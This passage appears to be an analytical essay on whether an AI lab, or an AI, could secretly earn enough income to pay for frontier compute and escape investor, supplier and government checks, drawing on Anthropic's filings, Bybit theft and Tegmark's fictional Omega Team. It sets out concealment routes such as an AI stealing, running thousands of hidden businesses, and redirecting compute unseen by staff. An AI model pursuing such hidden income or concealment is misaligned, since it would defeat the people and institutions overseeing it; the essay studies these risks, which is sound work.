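The thieves were better at hiding where the money went. Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, said in April that investigators could still trace about 69 per cent of it but had lost track of about 28 per cent, or roughly $400 million.

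Theft is easy for observers to spot because the victim notices the loss and has every reason to publicise it. A pension fund that sells shares to an AI slightly too cheaply, however, may never find out. The Bybit case is therefore weak evidence that people would notice lawful trading profits, but good evidence that an AI could not quietly steal enough to pay for frontier compute. It would need 26 thefts of this size to cover Anthropic's bill for a year.

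The table compares these sums with Anthropic's compute expense. It also includes what Tegmark's fictional Omega Team earned from small online tasks.

| Income | Amount | How much of Anthropic's compute it would buy |
|---|---|---|
| Omega Team, one day | $1 million | 13 minutes |
| Omega Team, one year at that rate | $365 million | 3.4 days |
| Bybit money that investigators lost track of | About $400 million | 4 days |
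| Whole Bybit theft | $1.5 billion | 14 days |
| Jane Street in India, 27 months | $4.3 billion | 40 days |

Even in fiction, larger sums attract attention. In the version of the story that *AGI achieved internally* (Thompson, 2023) reproduces, outsiders begin to suspect that the team's media company has a powerful AI when its revenue exceeds $100 million a day, close to Anthropic's real compute expense. The team spends part of the revenue on a disinformation campaign, which works fairly well because the plot depends on its success.

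### What the money buys

A lab that hid its income would still have to spend it on things other people can see. The chip supplier knows how many chips it sold, the power company knows how much electricity a site has requested, and local officials often have to approve the construction.

Epoch AI combines many of these traces in a public database of large AI data centres. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its researchers find sites through news reports and satellite images, then study permits and company announcements to estimate each site's power, computing capacity and cost. TechSpot reports that they also use land-use maps, gas turbine permits and pictures of cooling equipment. Cooling is a useful clue because nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, which the site has to remove. At Meta's Prometheus site in New Albany, Ohio, Epoch AI estimated a power draw of 691 megawatts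 and construction costs of $18 billion.

SemiAnalysis, a research company, sells its own satellite-based model to businesses, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. SemiAnalysis's customers may therefore know about sites that the public doesn't.

Whether anyone notices depends on how much compute the lab buys. At about $13 billion per gigawatt-year, the Omega Team's million dollars a day would rent 28 megawatts, which could be a small part of someone else's data centre. Anthropic's yearly bill would cover about three gigawatts, or more than four sites the size of Prometheus. A lab could spread that over many buildings, but few suppliers in the world could provide that much.

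Coverage is far from complete, however. When Epoch AI launched the database, it estimated that the 13 large American sites included held only about 15 per cent of the AI computing power that chip makers had delivered worldwide. It has since added more sites, and in November 2026 it published a study of a Huawei data centre in China. Satellite images also can't show who rents the computers or what they are running.

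Contracts can identify the tenant. On 20 May 2026, SpaceX disclosed in the prospectus for its share sale that Anthropic had agreed to pay it $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 (quoted in Willison, 2026). An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed the monthly figure to Business Insider, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*. Anthropic was still a private company and did not publish its own accounts until October. SpaceX had a good reason to disclose the contract, which helped explain how it would pay for its own loss-making AI business.

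Companies don't always disclose this much. SpaceX did not file the agreements themselves. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that when SEC staff asked about this, SpaceX based its case for leaving them out on either side's right to leave on 90 days' notice. The two companies later changed the terms, and Anthropic's prospectus revealed the new bill of about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. Cape Fear Advisors also points to a contract between Anthropic and the cloud company CoreWeave, reportedly worth $6.8 billion, which CoreWeave announced in a press release but did not mention in any of its SEC filings.

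So a big contract can stay out of one company's filings and appear in another's. To keep the SpaceX deal secret, Anthropic would have needed SpaceX, its bankers and its lawyers to agree that investors didn't need to be told about a customer paying $15 billion a year. A small private supplier would have been under less pressure to disclose the deal, but it couldn't have provided as much compute.

### The best case for concealment

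Concealment is more plausible if the lab spreads its income over many ordinary businesses instead of relying on a single very profitable one. If each business made $10 million a year, 3,900 of them would cover Anthropic's compute expense. The United States has more than six million companies with employees, so a few thousand more would hardly stand out. Private companies rarely have to publish accounts, and in March 2025 FinCEN exempted companies formed in the United States from having to report their real owners to it.

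Regulators might also be too busy to notice that the companies are linked. SEBI took more than a year to examine one famous firm that used accounts in its own name. An AI that ran thousands of dull, lawful businesses would give regulators much less reason to look, and no customer would need to know about the other businesses.

So each business could escape notice, but the money still has to reach whoever pays for the chips. The lab's bank would see thousands of payments from companies with the same owner, and any auditors would want to know why. Suppliers and lenders would also want proof that the lab could keep paying for years, so hidden income would be worth less to the lab than income it could show them.

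The plan also assumes that AI can run thousands of profitable businesses, and the online trials suggest that it can't yet. By the time it can, other people will probably have learned this from their own AI systems, so they will be more likely to suspect that a lab is running such businesses.

A large company could more easily earn the income unnoticed by using AI inside an existing, well-known business. If AI had raised Google's third-quarter revenue by 8 per cent at no extra cost, the increase would have slightly exceeded Anthropic's entire compute expense for the quarter. Google's accounts would show the extra money, but shareholders might see only that advertising had done well. No American accounting rule requires a company to separate the income earned by AI from the income earned by people, and there may be no sensible way to do so when both work on the same product.

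This is the most plausible way for a lab to earn large amounts of AI-generated income without outsiders realising. Investors would still know nearly everything they need to, because they can see the total profit and judge whether the company still depends on them. But it could mislead governments or competitors about what the AI can do.

The purpose of the compute is even easier to hide. If Anthropic's leaders had moved a tenth of its third-quarter compute, worth about $1 billion, from one research project to another, they would have needed no new building or contract, and the total expense would not have changed. The staff who assign the chips and run the projects would know, but if AI systems took over those jobs, fewer people could tell anyone.

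## Judging how much freedom from investors would change

If a lab paid for compute from its own income, its investors would lose only the power to refuse it more money. Anthropic's investors have largely given up that power for now, because they have already supplied enough cash for about six years of compute at the company's present size. They also have very few votes. OpenAI still needs new money every year, so extra income would free its leaders more than it would free Anthropic's. Customers, suppliers and governments could still constrain the leaders of both companies.

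### What investors can do

Shareholders can vote on major decisions, and some can choose members of the board of directors, which appoints and dismisses the chief executive. Lenders can attach conditions to a loan and demand early repayment if the company breaks them. Any shareholder or lender can also refuse to put in more money.

Suppose investors own 40 per cent of Alder, the invented lab, and the founders own the rest. The investors can't outvote the founders, but Alder needs $50 million from outside in Year 1, and the investors can refuse to provide it unless the founders drop a plan the investors oppose. By Year 3 Alder has $120 million left over, so that threat works only if the founders want to grow faster than this money allows. The investors still have 40 per cent of the votes and whatever rights their contracts give them.

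An investor's refusal also works only if other investors refuse too. If a plan is unpopular but likely to make money, the founders may find someone else to fund it at a slightly lower share price.

### Who controls Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's November filing describes five classes of share.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and others | 49.9% of the general vote, between them | Yes |
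| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects four of the seven directors | No |
| N | Amazon, Google and other business partners | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few limited matters | No |

The general vote elects the other three directors, so the founders can choose all three if they agree. Anthropic warned buyers of Class A shares that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to a shareholder vote. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports this warning and two exceptions. If most of the founders can't agree how to use their special share, its votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The share disappears after 90 days with fewer than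 three founders still at the company. Outside shareholders can therefore meaningfully influence votes only if the founders disagree or leave.

The trust is a more serious check on the founders, because a board majority can dismiss the chief executive. But existing trustees, not investors, appoint new trustees, for renewable one-year terms (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a public purpose and the interests of other people the company affects. The trust's directors could in principle dismiss a chief executive whom investors liked.

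It isn't clear how firmly the trust could resist the founders. Under Anthropic's earlier rules, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust without its trustees' consent. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* questioned for that reason whether the trust had any real power. Mowshowitz reads the 2026 filing as letting the founders overrule the trust if employees support them.

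Investors had slightly more formal power before Anthropic went public. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) explains that holders of preferred shares, the kind that early investors usually buy, elected one of the seven directors. That guaranteed seat no longer exists. Two people familiar with the plan to give the founders extra votes said it was meant to help insulate them from outside shareholders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*.

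Investors bought the shares anyway, as they often do. Lichtenberg reports that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of share. DeepSeek's investors also accepted non-voting shares.

OpenAI's investors don't choose its board either. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, which appoints and can replace the directors. The Foundation received about 26 per cent of the company, slightly less than Microsoft's 27 per cent or so, and the rest went to staff and other investors.

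But OpenAI still has to raise money from investors. At its third-quarter rate it was losing about $44 billion a year, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) reports that OpenAI had cut its target valuation to $1.25 trillion. At that valuation, OpenAI could cover a year of losses by selling about 3.5 per cent of the company. The lower target shows that investors can bargain over the price, but it is weak evidence that they could make OpenAI's leaders abandon a plan.

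### Conditions on loans and other funding

Some of Anthropic's funders have more influence through contracts than through shares. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, describes an agreement that lets Broadcom lend Anthropic up to $42 billion. Anthropic can use the loans only to pay rent on equipment it leases from Broadcom, and never receives cash. The interest rate is 9 per cent, or 13 per cent for notes issued while Anthropic is in breach of the agreement. Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on revenue targets.

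The terms Rijo describes concern rent, deliveries and revenue. They don't give Broadcom or Google a veto over what Anthropic does with its models, but they could make some plans expensive. If Anthropic's leaders stopped selling their best model to keep it for in-house use, they might miss Google's revenue targets and lose the funding just when they needed it.

### Spare cash and the discipline of raising money

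The economist Michael Jensen argued in *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers* (1986) that managers often want their company to grow even when growth is bad for shareholders, because running a bigger company brings more power and usually more pay. Investors can check this when managers have to raise money for a project, because they examine the project first and can refuse to fund it. If the company already has the cash, managers can go ahead without asking.

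Jensen's main example was the oil industry, which made enormous sums after prices rose in the 1970s. Oil companies spent much of the money on exploration that earned less than it cost, and on businesses they knew little about. Mobil, for example, bought the department store chain Montgomery Ward.

Jensen used "free cash flow" more narrowly than this reference does, to mean the cash left after a company has paid for every project likely to earn more than its cost of capital. A lab with many profitable uses for more compute may have none of this cash, even with billions in the bank. His theory was also about waste, whereas a lab's leaders might have a profitable plan that almost everyone still opposed. But the same mechanism applies, since leaders who already have the money don't need to persuade anyone to fund the plan.

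One of Jensen's remedies was debt. Managers can cut a dividend when they like, but they can't stop paying interest without risking bankruptcy, so debt forces them to pay out cash. Some of Anthropic's compute contracts have a similar effect because they require payment even for unused capacity. They limit how freely its leaders can spend the company's cash, although the money is owed to suppliers rather than investors.

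Another remedy was a takeover, in which a buyer acquires most of the votes and replaces the managers. Such deals were running at a record $180 billion a year when Jensen restated the argument in *The Free Cash Flow Theory of Takeovers*. Nobody could take over Anthropic this way without the founders' agreement, because new shares can't dilute their 50.1 per cent. In *The Lessons of Michael C. Jensen*, Stulz (2025) questions some people's claim that Jensen recanted his ideas in the 2000s.

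The usual reply to Jensen is that shareholders keep their legal rights after the company has spent their money. They can sue directors who act dishonestly or in their own interest, and can often get a court to let them inspect company records. Shareholders have these rights whether or not the company needs cash, so a lab that began with investors couldn't end those rights by earning more.

This reply is right about theft and deception but weaker against a plan that is merely unpopular. Under Delaware law, people who own $2 million of shares in a listed public benefit corporation can sue its directors for failing to balance the required interests. At $83 a share, that is only about 24,000 Anthropic shares. But the directors have a good defence if they were well informed, had no personal stake in the decision and reached a conclusion that some sensible person might approve. A court case can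 also take years, and the leaders may carry out the plan before it ends.

### OpenAI in November 2023

On 17 November 2023, the non-profit board that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat on the board.

Investors pressed for Altman's return. Microsoft offered jobs to him and any staff who wanted to follow, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to accept unless the board resigned. Within five days OpenAI had agreed to bring Altman back under a mostly new board.

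So investors without votes helped overturn a decision the board had every legal right to make. Formal powers are an incomplete guide to who can get their way. But the investors used their influence to protect the chief executive from the people trying to restrain him. Anyone who relies on investors to restrain a lab's leaders has to explain why investors would act differently next time.

They might, if a leader threatened their money. The board had not accused Altman of planning anything that would make OpenAI less valuable, while his dismissal threatened to empty the company of staff. The investors' influence is also hard to separate from the employees'. Microsoft's offer to hire the employees made their threat to leave believable, and they had financial reasons of their own, since many were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. If AI had been doing most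 of their work, their threat and Microsoft's offer would both have been much weaker.

### The money Anthropic already has

Anthropic had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. Zinner reports that the company expected to keep about $117 billion from its November share sales after fees, which brings the total to about $249 billion. Of the new money, $12.5 billion replaced funding that Google and AMD had promised to provide later if Anthropic met certain conditions, so Anthropic now has that money without having to meet them.

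The table shows how long $249 billion would last if Anthropic had no revenue. The third row assumes that payments under existing contracts rise by about 25 per cent a year after the first.

| What Anthropic pays for | How long the cash lasts |
|---|---|
| Compute at the third-quarter rate | 25 quarters |
| Compute and other costs at that rate, without the donation charge | 16 quarters |
| Compute it has already committed to buy, as payments fall due | 11 quarters |
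| Compute that quadruples every year | 6 quarters |

Losing all revenue is an extreme assumption, since customers already cover Anthropic's running costs. At its present size, the company could disappoint every investor and keep operating for years. The claim that its leaders must keep investors content is therefore wrong for now, even without any new kind of AI-generated income. The leaders are independent because their money came from shareholders, who, unlike lenders, can't ask for it back.

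Rapid growth in compute spending would soon change this. If that spending quadrupled every year while revenue and other costs stayed at their third-quarter level, the cash would last nearly seven quarters. Revenue left after other costs would account for less than three months of that time. Anthropic would have to return to investors by the middle of 2028.

The cash would also cover only about 28 per cent of Anthropic's $900.9 billion in stated commitments. EconoTimes reports a further $150 billion to $175 billion in expected payments under contracts without fixed amounts, which would reduce the share to about 23 per cent. Investors could regain their influence if sales disappointed, because Anthropic would need their money to help pay for compute it had already ordered.

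### Customers

A lab that earns its income from services depends on customers instead of investors. According to Rijo's account of the November filing, more than 1,900 of Anthropic's customers had each brought in over $1 million in the previous twelve months, and about 250 had brought in over $10 million. Most revenue comes from usage fees. Customers can cut that spending much faster than investors can withhold funding, because the company may not need another round for years.

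But a lab with a lot of cash can afford to lose customers. Anthropic's five largest bring in about 25 per cent of its revenue, or $4.2 billion a quarter at the third-quarter rate. Its cash could replace all of that revenue at that rate for more than 14 years. Customers would also have to know about the leaders' plan and care enough to switch, and so far they have been buying much more. Rijo reports that net revenue retention, which compares what the same customers spend now with what they spent a year earlier, was about 900 per cent.

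A lab's leaders would have more freedom if its money came from trading or from many small AI-run businesses, because people who don't know they are dealing with the lab can't boycott it.

### Suppliers

Extra income can't replace suppliers, because a lab needs that income mainly to pay them. Zinner notes that five of the seven companies in November's private share sale already sell Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. Amazon, which did not take part in that sale, owns 14.6 per cent of Anthropic, and Google owns 13.4 per cent, before counting the banks' extra shares. Both also supply Anthropic with compute, but their shares carry no ordinary votes.

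Suppliers can refuse new orders, and some, like SpaceX, will be able to end existing ones long before a replacement could arrive. Most long contracts give Anthropic better protection, since a supplier that stopped deliveries without a good reason could owe it damages.

Amazon and Google have strong reasons not to cut Anthropic off. At the $1.5 trillion valuation EconoTimes gives, Google's stake is worth about $200 billion, more than the $121.3 billion Anthropic has agreed to pay Google's cloud business. Google would lose about $2 billion for every 1 per cent fall in Anthropic's share price. Microsoft, which was also both a supplier to OpenAI and an investor in it, sided with OpenAI's chief executive in 2023. Zinner points out that suppliers' contractual rights are not evidence that any supplier has used them to put pressure on Anthropic.

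If one supplier refused an order because it disliked the leaders' plans, a lab with several suppliers and plenty of cash could also offer the order to the others, each of which would know that a competitor might take it. Suppliers might find it hard to refuse together, because competition law can forbid rivals from organising a boycott. Money would not be much of an obstacle either. If Anthropic lost a quarter of its compute and had to pay double to replace it, this would cost about $2.5 billion more each quarter at the third-quarter rate, or 1 per cent of its cash.

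This is a good argument against relying on any single cloud company, but it assumes that another supplier has machines to spare. Anthropic was already paying high prices for short-notice compute in the third quarter, when nobody was trying to cut it off. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD also all depend on TSMC to make their leading chips, so labs have less choice further up the supply chain. It is hard for a lab to bargain away TSMC's leverage, although TSMC has little commercial reason to use it against a customer's customer.

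### Governments

The chip companies have to follow American export rules, so a lab that was in a dispute with the US government could not solve the problem by changing supplier. A government can also refuse permits for a data centre or forbid the release of a model.

In June 2026 Anthropic had about $122 billion in cash and investments and was making an operating profit, but this did not protect it from government intervention. On 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls to force it to withdraw its two most advanced models, which it could not restore until 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Officials secured both restrictions without owning shares in the companies or withholding money from them.

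However, governments may not want to restrain a lab's leaders. They might support the leaders' plan or depend on the lab's models. Forcing a lab to withdraw a model from customers doesn't necessarily stop the lab from using it in-house, where it might still earn money from trading or the lab's own businesses. Officials would have to find out about that use before they could stop it.
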